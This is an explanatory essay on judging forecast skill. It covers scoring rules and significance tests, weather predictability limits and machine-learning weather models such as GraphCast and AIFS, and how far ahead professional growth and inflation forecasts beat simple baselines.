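Tornadoes were rare enough in Finley's districts that a constant forecast of the base rate would have had a good Brier score without any skill. Mason (2008) points out that forecasters learn such base rates quickly. Forecasts of armed conflict have the same problem, since most countries are at peace in most months.

Suppose ten events occur in 1,000 cases. Forecasting 0% every time gives a Brier score of 0.0100, and forecasting 1% every time gives 0.0099. Another forecaster gives 30% to 20 cases, six of which turn out to be events, and 0.4% to the remaining 980, which include the other four. This is a valuable warning system, but its Brier score of 0.0082 looks almost the same as those of the constant forecasts. Its skill score against the base rate, 0.17, describes it better but still doesn't show that six of the ten events came with a warning, so a table of hits, misses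 and false alarms is worth including as well.

The Brier score also barely penalises false certainty here. Someone who calls all ten events impossible gets a skill score of −0.01 but an infinitely bad logarithmic score. For an event such as a nuclear accident, the difference between 0% and 1% may matter more than anything else in the forecast.

The ten events supply nearly all of the score, so the effective sample size is much closer to 10 than to 1,000. Extreme values cause the same problem in forecasts of quantities. Mason compares forecasts of January–March rainfall at Kalbarri in Western Australia with observed rainfall over the 30 years from 1971 to 2000. The correlation is 0.39, but it drops to 0.08 without the three wettest years, which account for more than half of the total variance.

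### Selected questions and shared causes

A well-informed forecaster can score worse than an ignorant one because of how the organisers chose the questions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests AI models on simulated worlds such as games of FreeCiv, describes how this happens. Suppose an event's probability varies between worlds and averages 20%, and forecasters can't tell which worlds have the higher probabilities. The best forecast is then 20% for every world. But if the organisers pick worlds so that the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average in their selection is 50%. The average squared gap from the true probabilities is then 0.173 for a forecaster who always says 20%, and 0.083 for one who always says 50%.

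*ForecastBench-Sim* corrects for uneven sampling by weighting each question by the number of candidates it represents. If the organisers selected 30 of 600 unlikely events and 30 of 60 likely ones, each selected unlikely event would count 20 times and each selected likely one twice.

Organisers of real-world forecasting tournaments don't know the true probabilities of the events they ask about. They tend to ask about coups in countries where people are already talking about one. The historical base rate is too low for such questions, so a contestant can beat it just by noticing that somebody thought the question worth asking. Organisers would do better to ask the same question about every country, or about a random sample of countries. Otherwise, they should take the base rate from earlier questions that they chose in the same way.

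A skill score can also mislead when the questions share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) uses an American presidential election as its example. Suppose 50 questions about taxes, trade and appointments all depend on who wins an evenly balanced race. An honest forecaster says 50% on each and is certain to get a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question with 90% confidence, which gives a score of either 0.01 or 0.81, an average of 0.41. The gambler is a worse forecaster but has a 50% chance of beating the honest one. If two gamblers back different parties, one of them will always beat the honest forecaster.

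With 50 questions and one election, there is really one observation. In less extreme cases, if the score differences on n questions have an average correlation r with each other, the information is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. For 100 questions and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 17. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends testing over several separate periods, since a forecaster who bets everything on one hidden cause is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

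### Luck and the Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed what became the usual test of whether one forecaster's lead over another could be luck. The first step is to subtract the forecaster's error score from the baseline's on each occasion. The test then divides the average of these T differences by its standard error:

DM = average difference / √(V/T)

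If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the result will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. When the occasions are independent, V is the variance of the differences.

Overlapping forecasts break that independence. Someone who forecasts growth over the next four quarters, and does so every quarter, will miss an unexpected recession several times in a row, because each forecast period shares three quarters with the next. Forecasts made h periods ahead overlap with their neighbours up to h − 1 periods away, so V has to include those links:

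V = variance + 2 × (sum of the covariances between differences 1, 2, …, h − 1 periods apart)

If the correlations for the four-quarter forecasts are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, V is 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4 times the plain variance, and the standard error doubles. Eighty quarterly forecasts then contain only as much information as 20 independent ones. Ignoring the overlap would inflate a DM value of 1.5 to 3.

The correction needs a reasonable amount of data. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that the variance estimate V can be negative, which is impossible for a real variance. In their simulations of forecasts six periods ahead, V was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and more than 40% of the time with eight. A common adjustment for small samples raises the threshold for significance and shrinks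 the test statistic, by about 18% for 20 forecasts made four periods ahead. Harvey and colleagues found that a different way of estimating V, which always gives a positive value, worked best for long lead times.

Persistent errors in a naive baseline can make a forecast's skill hard to confirm. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2025) compared a simple statistical model of euro-area inflation with two rules, a constant 2% (the inflation target) and a rolling average. The model was more accurate at short horizons, but a test of equal accuracy could not confirm the difference because the rules' errors stayed in the same direction for long stretches. A good forecast may therefore have more trouble passing the test against a poor rule than against a decent one. If the errors are persistent enough, the test can also find a difference where there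 is none, so Coroneo and Iacone advise checking for persistence first.

Running the test separately at a dozen lead times gives a dozen chances of a lucky result. *Evaluating Forecasts at Multiple Horizons* presents a version that tests several lead times together.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a forecaster's Brier score is better than the baseline's by 0.01 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. This is roughly what happens when the forecaster knows that the chance is 60% on some questions and 40% on the others, while the baseline forecast is 50% on all of them.

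With n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.1/√n. The forecaster passes the test if the measured advantage is more than 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing, the true advantage has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in all:

0.01 = 2.8 × 0.1/√n, so √n = 28 and n = 784

With 100 questions, this forecaster would pass only about 17% of the time. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 with the same standard deviation would take 196 questions. Many tournaments have only about 100 questions, and the outcomes of some of those share causes, so failing to find skill is often weak evidence that there is none.

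Luck matters even more when choosing the best of many contestants. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Contestants' typical errors in estimating those probabilities ranged from zero for the best to 30 percentage points for the worst. In one-on-one comparisons, the better forecaster usually won. A contestant with typical errors of 10 points beat one with errors of 15 points 78% of the time, and one with errors of 20 points 92% of the time. But the winner of the whole tournament was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate never won.

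For example, if every true probability is 50%, a perfect forecaster always says 50% and always scores 0.25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 0.26, but luck moves that up or down by about 0.01, so the contestant has around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. In a field of hundreds, some of these contestants are bound to score below 0.25 and rank ahead of every perfect forecaster.

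Aldous assumes that contestants' errors are independent, but real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. The paradox also disappears when even the best contestants miss the true probabilities by 15 points. Winners then tend to come from the more accurate part of the field, though less reliably than one might expect. Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so it is hard to know which version of the model real tournaments resemble. A second tournament with new questions is a more direct test of skill, because only skill should carry over.

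### A checklist for claims of skill

- Look for the forecaster's raw score, the baseline's raw score and the number of forecasts.
- Find out when the forecaster chose the baseline, and whether its base rates come from other data.
- If the questions are of different kinds, ask for the skill score within each kind.
- For rare events, count the events, and check how many of them the forecaster warned about.
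- Ask who picked the questions and by what rule.
- Estimate how many separate causes or periods the questions cover. A hundred questions about one election are close to a single question.
- Check that the advantage is at least twice its standard error, after allowing for overlapping forecasts.
- If the forecaster was the best of a large group, wait for results on new questions.

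## How far ahead can the weather be forecast, and how is the limit measured?

Forecasts of the large-scale weather pattern are now useful for about eight to ten days, and that range has grown by about a day per decade since 1980. Much of the evidence comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which began operational global forecasts on 1 August 1979 (ECMWF, 2025).

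ECMWF estimates the current state of the atmosphere from observations, then uses a model of atmospheric physics to calculate the weather for the next two weeks. It runs the model once for a single forecast and fifty more times, from slightly different starting conditions, for an ensemble. The forecast probability of an event is the share of ensemble runs in which it happens.

### Anomaly correlation

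Anyone can predict that Madrid will be hot in July, so ECMWF scores anomalies, which are departures from climatology for the place and time of year. Anomaly correlation compares the forecast anomalies with the real ones across a map:

anomaly correlation = sum of (forecast anomaly × real anomaly) / √(sum of squared forecast anomalies × sum of squared real anomalies)

On a real map, larger areas count for more, and the forecasters first subtract the map's average anomaly.

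Suppose temperatures in four cities are forecast to differ from normal by +4, −4, +3 and −3 °C, and the actual differences are +6, −2, +1 and −5 °C. The anomaly correlation is 50/√(50 × 66), or 0.87. The squared errors total 16, compared with 66 for climatology, so the skill score is 0.76. Doubling every forecast anomaly would raise the squared errors to 66 and reduce the skill score to zero, but the correlation would still be 0.87 because it measures the pattern of the anomalies and not their overall size.

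If the forecast anomalies are as large as the real ones on average, the forecast's squared error is 2(1 − A) times climatology's, where A is the anomaly correlation. An anomaly correlation of 0.8 then gives a skill score of 0.60 against climatology, 0.6 gives 0.20, and 0.5 gives zero.

According to ECMWF's user guide, the forecast positions of highs and lows stop being useful when the anomaly correlation falls below 0.6. The single forecast typically falls to 0.6 around day 8 or 9, and the ensemble average around day 10. Averaging removes the details on which the ensemble's runs disagree, which are mostly unpredictable. For the pattern about 5.5 km up, the ensemble average is as good on day 9 as one of its runs is on day 7.

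ECMWF uses a stricter threshold in its main published measure. Every month since 1981, it has recorded the lead time at which the anomaly correlation drops below 0.8 for forecasts of the height where air pressure is 500 hectopascals, about half the pressure at sea level. The US weather service tracks both thresholds in NOAA's *GEFS Anomaly Correlation Coefficient (2017–2024)*.

A one-week forecast in 2020 was about as good as a three-day forecast in 1980, according to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020). Rabier, ECMWF's former director-general, says in *50 years of ECMWF* that the seven-day forecast of 2020 was as good as the five-day forecast of 2000. Haiden (2026) reports in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* that errors in five-day forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km up have fallen by 40% since 1985. At two metres above the ground,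 where local terrain matters more, they have fallen by 25% in 30 years.

### Climatology, no-change and a frozen model

ECMWF compares the CRPS of its ensemble with that of a climatological distribution. Its main measure is the lead time at which the skill score for temperature at an altitude of 1.5 km drops below 25%, the point where the forecast's CRPS is three quarters of climatology's. ECMWF reported that this lead time, averaged over 12 months, passed 10 days in Europe for the first time in 2024.

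The variable and the threshold both affect the answer. For rain, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, use much lower thresholds because skill fades sooner:

| Forecast | Threshold | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale pattern, single forecast | Anomaly correlation of 0.6 | 8–9 days |
| Large-scale pattern, ensemble average | Anomaly correlation of 0.6 | 10 days |
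| Temperature 1.5 km up in Europe, ensemble | CRPS skill of 25% | Just over 10 days |
| Daily rain, ensemble | CRPS skill of 10% | 7 days |

None of these is the predictability horizon in the strict sense, since a forecast with a CRPS skill score of 10% still beats climatology.

ECMWF also compares its six-day forecasts with no-change forecasts. In 2025 the six-day forecasts' average error for the year reached a record low in both hemispheres. No-change forecasts had also become slightly more accurate in the southern hemisphere, so the weather there was probably easier to forecast. They had become less accurate in the northern hemisphere, which makes the record there more impressive. ECMWF calculates its skill scores against no-change from root-mean-square errors, so a forecast with half the error of no-change scores 50%. It would score 75% if the errors were squared.

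The error of a no-change forecast is a crude measure of how hard a year was to predict, because a year with rapidly changing weather may still be easy for a good model. ECMWF gets a better measure from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, because it makes the ERA5 forecasts for every year with the same older version of its forecasting system. When the errors of these forecasts rise and fall together with those of the current model, the weather is the likely cause, but if the current model's errors shrink relative to ERA5's, the forecasting has improved.

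ECMWF's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclone positions had an average error slightly below 150 km in the latest season, the lowest ever. But the gap between their errors and those of ERA5 forecasts has hardly changed in several years, so the low error was due in large part to cyclones that were easier to forecast. Rain forecasts became less skilful after 2022, but this was also mostly due to the weather, because ERA5's scores fell too.

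Comparing forecasts with ERA5's can also reveal improvements. The lead time at which anomaly correlation drops below 0.8 did not clearly increase in 2025. Relative to ERA5, however, the ensemble made its biggest gain in over a decade, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. The gain came from an upgrade to the physics model in November 2024. Haiden and colleagues explain that year-to-year variation partly hides the gain in anomaly correlation, and that the single forecast has improved less than the ensemble. Because ERA5 has no ensemble in this test, ECMWF turns each ERA5 forecast into a bell curve, using the average and spread of ERA5's errors over the previous 30 days.

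### Why forecasts lose their skill

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting conditions grow until the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a random day from the same season would be. The well-known limit of two weeks goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors doubled about every five days in an early simulation of the global atmosphere. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in 14 days, so one that starts at a seventh of its maximum size reaches the maximum in two weeks.

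If errors always doubled in five days, halving the starting error would add five days each time, and better instruments could extend forecasts indefinitely. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued for a fixed limit, using a simplified model in which errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to larger scales. Measuring ever smaller features therefore adds less and less time. If the first improvement adds five days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed ten.

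Both parts of the argument have weaknesses. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces how researchers extrapolated the two weeks from the five-day doubling time. It proposes the name "Predictability Limit Hypothesis" and compares the limit to Moore's law, another extrapolation, which predicts steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Lorenz's model leaves out friction and the temperature contrasts that feed storms outside the tropics, and he later accepted that this made it a poor tool for estimating the real limit.

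Vonich and Hakim (2026) recount in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* that later simulations gave similar figures anyway. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend skill outside the tropics to about 15 days, about six days longer than ECMWF's single forecast is skilful now. A tenfold cut is about 3.3 halvings, so each halving would add about two days, far less than the five in Charney's model. At a gain of one day per decade, forecasters would need more than 60 years to reach 15 days.

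Other studies have run a model twice from almost identical starting conditions to see how long the two runs stay similar. The differences stopped growing after about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days in the tropics. One estimate of the limit for ensemble forecasts is about 23 days. These figures are compatible with Zhang's 15 days because they are based on more lenient definitions of skill.

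### What machine-learning models have added

The newest gains come from models that learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats the process with its own predictions as input. ECMWF put its version, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into regular service in February 2025 as a single forecast and in July as an ensemble.

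In ECMWF's 2025 evaluation, these models forecast the large-scale pattern outside the tropics about a third of a day further ahead than its physics model, at the same level of accuracy. That lead equals around three years of progress at the historical rate, or the physics model's lead over those of other weather centres. The lead of these models tends to shrink unless ECMWF retrains them on recent data.

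Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's errors are 5–15% smaller than the physics model's for most variables in forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. AIFS forecasts rain half a day to a full day further ahead with the same accuracy. It also forecasts the positions of tropical cyclones about half a day further ahead, but tends to make the storms too weak. Haiden's figures from June 2026 are similar, with the ensemble's CRPS up to 15% lower for temperature near the ground and up to 10% lower for temperature 1.5 km up. ECMWF introduced new versions of both systems in May 2026, and describes the new physics model's use of ocean and sea-ice observations as fully coupled.

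Some of the gain for single forecasts may come from smoothing. Training a model to minimise squared error moves its forecasts towards the average when the outcome is uncertain, as the best mix of no-change and climatology does. But smoothing can't be the full explanation, because AIFS's ensemble also scores better on CRPS, a proper score for the whole distribution.

AIFS has not replaced the physics model either. It takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system, which uses about 60 million of the 800 million observations ECMWF collects each day, according to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

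### Could a forecast last a month?

Vonich and Hakim argue that the two-week limit is wrong, at least for large weather patterns. They searched for starting conditions from which GraphCast would reproduce the weather that occurred. They began with ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere, ran the model for two days and compared the result with the real weather. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how changing each starting value would affect the error, and they adjusted the values to reduce it. After many rounds of adjustment, they lengthened the forecast by three days and continued.

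They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. After tuning over 14 days, the average squared error ten days ahead was 86% lower than that of ordinary GraphCast forecasts, so the root-mean-square error fell by about 63%. The improvement was at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they tuned over 32 days. The anomaly correlation of these forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and was still statistically distinguishable from that of the ordinary forecasts at 33 days.

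Nobody can forecast this way, because tuning the starting conditions requires knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim call their result an existence proof because it shows that some starting conditions keep the model close to reality for about four weeks. The only part of the corrections that could be reused is their average, which strengthens the tropical circulation that rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Adding that average to every starting state reduced errors by only 1–2% over 30 days, and the average was calculated from the same year's outcomes.

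The starting conditions also have to be extremely precise. The usual 32-bit numbers were too coarse for tuning beyond 14 days, so Vonich and Hakim used 64-bit numbers for the longer period. They also found that small random errors in GraphCast double about once a day after the first few days. At that rate, gaining ten more days of skill would require starting errors about a thousand times smaller.

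The existence proof is also open to doubt. If the tuned starting conditions were simply closer to the truth, they should also help other models. Vonich and Hakim tried them in Pangu-Weather, Huawei's machine-learning model. Its error fell by at most 21%, on day 4, when GraphCast's fell by 62%, and some forecasts got worse. So a large part of the tuning probably compensates for GraphCast's own flaws. Their earlier study of a single heatwave, in the Pacific Northwest in June 2021, had found similar gains in both models, but the larger sample weakens that result. The test put Pangu-Weather at some disadvantage, because it could use only one of the two tuned starting states and works on a finer grid.

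A second doubt is that the tuning exploits quirks of the network, just as altering a few pixels can make an image classifier misidentify an object. Vonich and Hakim reply that the corrections form physically sensible patterns and are about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere. They also repeatedly got the same lower limit on the error, even with ten times as many rounds of tuning.

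The main dispute is over how much small weather features affect large ones. GraphCast's grid cells in this experiment were one degree wide, about 110 km at the equator, so it couldn't represent thunderstorms or the fast-growing errors that start in them. Vonich and Hakim note that if such errors ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting state on a coarse grid should give a good forecast for a month. They conclude that small features affect large ones only weakly. Another possibility is that the tuning, which used the observed outcome, adjusted the starting state to imitate the effects of storms that had not yet formed. A forecaster could not have measured those effects at the start.

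The number of starting values is 1.6% of the number of values the 32-day forecast had to match, which limits how much of the match tuning alone could produce. But successive weather maps are very similar, so this constraint is weaker than the figure suggests. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that two weeks is a fundamental limit, but the practical horizon for forecasting daily weather is still about ten days.

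### Weeks and seasons ahead

Beyond two weeks, forecasters predict averages over a week or more. Daily fluctuations mostly cancel out in an average, while slow influences such as warm seas or dry soil push every day in the same direction. Suppose the variance of daily temperature is 10 units, 1 from slow influences and 9 from the weather. A forecast based only on the slow influences then has a skill score of 0.10 against climatology for a single day. If a month contains the equivalent of six independent spells of weather, averaging cuts the weather's variance to 1.5 units and leaves that of the slow influences at 1. The skill score for the monthly average is then 1/2.5, or 0.40.

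Even so, skill three or four weeks ahead is low. ECMWF tests how well its forecasts identify unusually warm weeks in summer and unusually cold weeks in winter, against a no-change baseline that carries forward the model's own forecast for the preceding week or two. The forecasts beat this baseline by more in winter than in summer. This has been true of week 2 for many years, but it is new in weeks 3 and 4. The large winter lead in those later weeks is largely due to a weaker baseline, because the northern hemisphere has lately had no long spells of stationary weather in winter. ECMWF's advisory committee saw no robust increase in skill for weeks 3 and 4. Haiden still finds some skill at predicting extreme temperatures up to week 5, though it falls most sharply shortly after week 2.

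In 2025 ECMWF started the AI Weather Quest, a competition in forecasting temperature, air pressure and rain three and four weeks ahead. Teams submit forecasts every week, before the outcome is known, so their models can't have learned the answers. ECMWF reports that 42 teams entered in the first year. A team led by Microsoft won the December 2025 to February 2026 round with a system that uses AI to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. A team from the Jiangsu Climate Center in China came second for three weeks ahead and third for four, with a method for rain that took fewer than 100 extra lines of code. ECMWF's AIFS team came third for three weeks ahead and fourth for four, with the best model that uses no physics-based forecasts.

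These rankings don't show how much skill the best teams have. ECMWF's announcement of the results gives no margins over climatology, and a team can rank first while barely beating climatology. One period also covers only 13 weeks of a single winter, and the leaders were close together, so luck may have decided their order.

The most predictable influence on a whole season is El Niño. The tropical Pacific warms and cools over many months because the ocean stores far more heat than the air, and its temperature shifts rainfall and winds around the world. ECMWF forecasts that ran 13 months ahead signalled the 2023 El Niño but exaggerated its strength. They also predicted the return to cooler conditions in 2024, but too early. Seasonal skill is generally high in the tropics and low or indistinguishable from zero in most of Europe. When the Pacific is close to normal, as in 2025, skill outside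 the Pacific is modest.

A seasonal forecast can get the direction right without having skill. In May 2024 ECMWF predicted 23 Atlantic tropical storms, against an average of about 13, and 18 formed, so the forecast and climatology both missed by about five. ECMWF also predicted about twice the usual total storm energy, but the result was only about 20% above average, so climatology was closer. One season in one ocean is too little evidence to show whether the system has skill, but it would be misleading to say that this forecast "correctly predicted an active season".

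A fair baseline for seasonal forecasts includes the global warming trend. Most recent months in Europe have been warmer than the 1993–2016 average that ECMWF uses for comparison. ECMWF predicted this in its seasonal forecasts, but a forecaster who added the warming trend to that average would have predicted the same. ECMWF's forecasts missed the extreme heat in southern Europe in June 2025, and indicated the few cold months only by predicting less warmth than usual.

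### Why weather skill is measurable

ECMWF can detect improvements of a few percent because its two main runs per day give about 730 global forecasts a year for each lead time. Successive forecasts share some of their errors, but those started several days apart share surprisingly few. Vonich and Hakim estimate that their 61 forecasts, started six days apart, were equivalent to 52 independent ones even at a lead time of 35 days.

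The World Meteorological Organization also sets the regions, grid and scores in advance, and weather centres exchange their results. Centres still have some freedom, because they often check forecasts against their own estimates of what the weather was. In the tropics, a centre can get a lower error by producing smoother estimates, and ECMWF ranks higher there when forecasts are compared with weather balloon measurements instead.

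With the long record, forecasters can calculate a good climatology, train machine-learning models and rerun an old system on new weather. They can also test a new model on decades of past starting conditions from ERA5 before they rely on it. An economist who forecasts a country's quarterly growth gets only four outcomes a year, and the statistics office may revise them later.

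## How far ahead do forecasts of growth and inflation beat a simple rule?

Professional forecasts of quarterly economic growth beat the historical average up to about two quarters ahead. For inflation, how far ahead they beat a simple rule depends more on the baseline, because a no-change forecast is almost as accurate as professional forecasts a year ahead.

### Content horizons

Economists usually define the predictability horizon by comparing forecasts with climatology. A forecast made h quarters ahead is uninformative if

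average squared error at h quarters ≥ variance of the quantity

The variance is climatology's squared error, so an uninformative forecast has a skill score of zero or less.

For forecasters who make the best use of what they know,

average squared error = variance of the outcomes − variance of the forecasts

Such forecasters depart from the average only as far as their evidence justifies. That evidence gets weaker as the lead time grows, so their forecasts eventually settle at the average. For example, the longer-range forecasts of US inflation that the firm Consensus Economics collected in 2016 settled at about 2.3%, close to the 2.27% that inflation had averaged over the previous two decades.

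Galbraith and Tkacz use "content horizon" for the longest lead time at which a forecast is still informative. In *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* they estimated it for a variety of economic quantities and found that many studies in a large sample of published forecasting work gave forecasts well beyond it. They note that meteorologists rarely do this outside experiments.

The definition only works for a quantity with a steady average. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, usually grows, so almost any guess beats its long-run average. Economists therefore test forecasts of growth rates, and how far ahead these are informative depends on which growth rate they choose. Galbraith and Tkacz found that forecasts of growth from one quarter to the next were barely informative beyond one quarter ahead, but forecasts of growth over a whole year were informative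 up to about four quarters ahead.

### Testing for the horizon

These estimates came without a test of whether they could be luck. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, supplied two. The first compares errors:

1. Take all the forecasts made h quarters ahead. From the squared error of each, subtract the squared error of the average outcome over the same quarters.
2. Add up these differences and divide by the variance of the outcomes, adjusted for links between neighbouring quarters.
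3. If the result is below 0.0039, count the forecasts as informative.
4. Repeat for one quarter further ahead until the forecasts fail. The last lead time at which they passed is the horizon.

The threshold is almost zero, so forecasts pass if they are about as accurate as the average. This is stricter than it sounds because the average is calculated with hindsight, from the same outcomes. A forecaster who knew only the true long-run average would nearly always be less accurate than it, and would get below 0.0039 by luck 5% of the time.

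The ordinary Diebold-Mariano test does not account for this. When Breitung and Knüppel simulated samples of 50 forecasts with a little real skill (a skill score of about 0.07), the ordinary test detected it 12% of the time and the new test 71%. But the new test gives too many false positives. With 50 forecasts from a model fitted to 200 earlier quarters, it found skill in useless forecasts about 11% of the time.

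Their other test is stricter with useless forecasts. It fits a line to the forecasts and outcomes,

outcome = a + b × forecast + error

and counts the forecasts as informative if b is clearly above zero. Forecasts that are always two points too high can pass, because the line corrects for that. Finley's tornado forecasts would have passed a test of this kind too.

Breitung and Knüppel applied both tests to Consensus Economics' quarterly surveys for the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy, Canada, France and the euro area. They used the average forecast of each panel, for the current quarter and up to six quarters ahead. The full sample had 79 quarters, from 1996 to 2016. The median horizons across countries, in quarters, were:

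| Quantity | Comparing errors | Fitting a line |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth on the previous quarter | 1.5 | 2 |
| Consumer price inflation over a year | 3 | 3 |
| Growth in household consumption on the previous quarter | 0.5 | 3 |
| Change in the three-month interest rate | 2 | 2 |

The error comparison showed GDP growth forecasts beating the simple rule up to one quarter ahead in Japan, Germany, Italy and Canada, two in the United States, the euro area and France, and three in the United Kingdom. The fitted line gave horizons of five quarters for Italy and four for France. It also gave much longer horizons for household consumption, probably because those forecasts were biased.

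The three-quarter horizon for inflation is about the least that a competent forecaster should manage, and the panels rarely did better. Inflation over a year is roughly the sum of four quarterly price changes. When someone forecasts the annual rate two quarters ahead, one of those changes has already happened, so they can beat climatology by using the average for the other three. If quarterly changes were independent, this alone would give a skill score of 0.25. Forecasters usually also know something about the current quarter, which extends the horizon to three quarters.

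Tax changes can greatly lengthen the horizon over which inflation forecasts are informative. Breitung and Knüppel left out periods when Japan and the United Kingdom made large changes in value-added tax, which governments announce well in advance and which feed into prices. With those periods included, the Japanese inflation forecasts were informative for at least six quarters, though the added skill came from knowing about the tax changes in advance.

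Both tests can also miss weak skill. In one simulation, growth had a correlation of 0.42 between successive quarters, as in the United States, so some skill remained at every lead time. With 100 forecasts, the error comparison usually found skill no further than one quarter ahead, and it found skill at all four lead times tried in only 3% of samples. But the skill it missed was tiny. Even the ideal forecast in this simulation has a skill score of only 0.03 two quarters ahead and 0.005 three quarters ahead, compared with 0.18 one quarter ahead. A larger sample might extend the statistical horizon to a year without making the forecasts any more useful.

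The more serious limitation is that the horizon shows how far ahead these panels could forecast, rather than a limit set by the economy itself. Someone with better data or a better model might forecast further ahead.

### Eighteen months or two quarters?

In *How Far Ahead Can We Forecast?*, Isiklar and Lahiri found a much longer horizon. They used Consensus Economics' monthly surveys of GDP growth forecasts for 18 developed countries from 1989 to 2004, with 24 lead times, and concluded that the forecasts had little value beyond 18 months.

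Most of the gap comes from what the forecasters were forecasting. Isiklar and Lahiri's target was growth for a whole calendar year, which compares average GDP in one year with average GDP in the year before. To a close approximation, this is a weighted sum of seven quarterly growth rates:

| Quarter | Q2, year before | Q3, year before | Q4, year before | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
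| Weight | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Three of the seven quarters fall before the target year begins. Eighteen months before the end of the target year is the middle of the previous year, so a forecaster who can forecast two quarters ahead has some information about all three. If quarterly growth rates are independent and equally variable, those quarters account for 14/44, or 32%, of the variance of annual growth. A forecaster who knew them exactly but knew nothing about the target year would have a skill score of 0.32.

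So the two results are compatible. Forecasters can predict annual growth 18 months before the year ends largely because the figure depends so much on what happened before the year began. The samples and methods also differ. Isiklar and Lahiri covered more countries and an earlier period, and monthly surveys measure lead time more finely than quarterly ones.

Isiklar and Lahiri found that forecasts improved most about 14 months before the end of the year being forecast, in the autumn of the previous year. This is probably because forecasters can then begin to predict the quarters around New Year, which count heavily towards the annual figure.

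### Professional forecasters against no-change

The longest record for the United States is the *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, which began in 1968 and has been run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia since 1990. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, compared the survey's average error with those of two simple rules. One predicts no change from the previous quarter. The other is an autoregression, whose forecast is a weighted sum of recent values, with weights estimated from the previous 60 quarters.

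The table gives the survey's root-mean-square error divided by each rule's, so the no-change columns are Theil's U. Numbers below 1 mean the survey was more accurate.

| Quantity | No-change, 1 quarter ahead | No-change, 4 quarters ahead | Autoregression, 1 quarter ahead | Autoregression, 4 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
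| Unemployment rate | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Ten-year Treasury bond rate | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Stark's data run from 1985 to 2007, or from 1993 for the bond rate. They cover a calm period before the financial crisis and the pandemic, so they may not show how well the survey does in turbulent times. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* has newer figures.

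For GDP growth, the no-change columns make the survey look more skilful than it was. Its ratio a year ahead is 0.74, but always forecasting the average gives 1/√2, or 0.71, when successive values are uncorrelated. The professionals therefore did about as well a year ahead as someone who gave the same number every time. The comparison with the autoregression supports this, because an autoregression's forecast returns to the average as the lead time grows, and the survey's ratio against it is 0.98.

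The survey's clearest success is unemployment. Unemployment moves slowly, so a no-change forecast is a respectable baseline, but the survey's error ratio of 0.77 a year ahead gives it a skill score of 0.40. At that horizon, its bond-rate forecasts were already less accurate than no-change.

*Has Macro Forecasting Failed?*, from 1992, was more favourable. It compared forecasters' errors with those of several naive rules, including the last known level, the last change, the historical average and an autoregression, and the forecasters' errors were smaller in every comparison listed. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico later found that the US survey's advantage declined after the 1980s.

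### Central banks and the euro area

Federal Reserve staff prepare forecasts for the committee that sets US interest rates, in documents long known as Greenbooks. Chang and Hanson (2015), in *The Accuracy of Forecasts Prepared for the Federal Open Market Committee*, scored the forecasts from 1997 to 2008 for ten quantities, including GDP, inflation and unemployment. Their baselines were a no-change forecast, an autoregression that uses only the latest value, and a weighted average of standard models "commonly taught to first-year economics graduate students".

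The staff were significantly more accurate than the baselines at lead times of less than a quarter. A year ahead, at least one baseline was typically as good as the staff. Forecasts of consumption and unemployment did relatively well, while forecasts of inflation, government spending and business inventories did poorly.

The one-year comparison is a little harsh on the staff, because nobody in 1997 could have known which of the three baselines would do best for each quantity. Still, the staff had detailed data and a large team, and the baselines take minutes to run.

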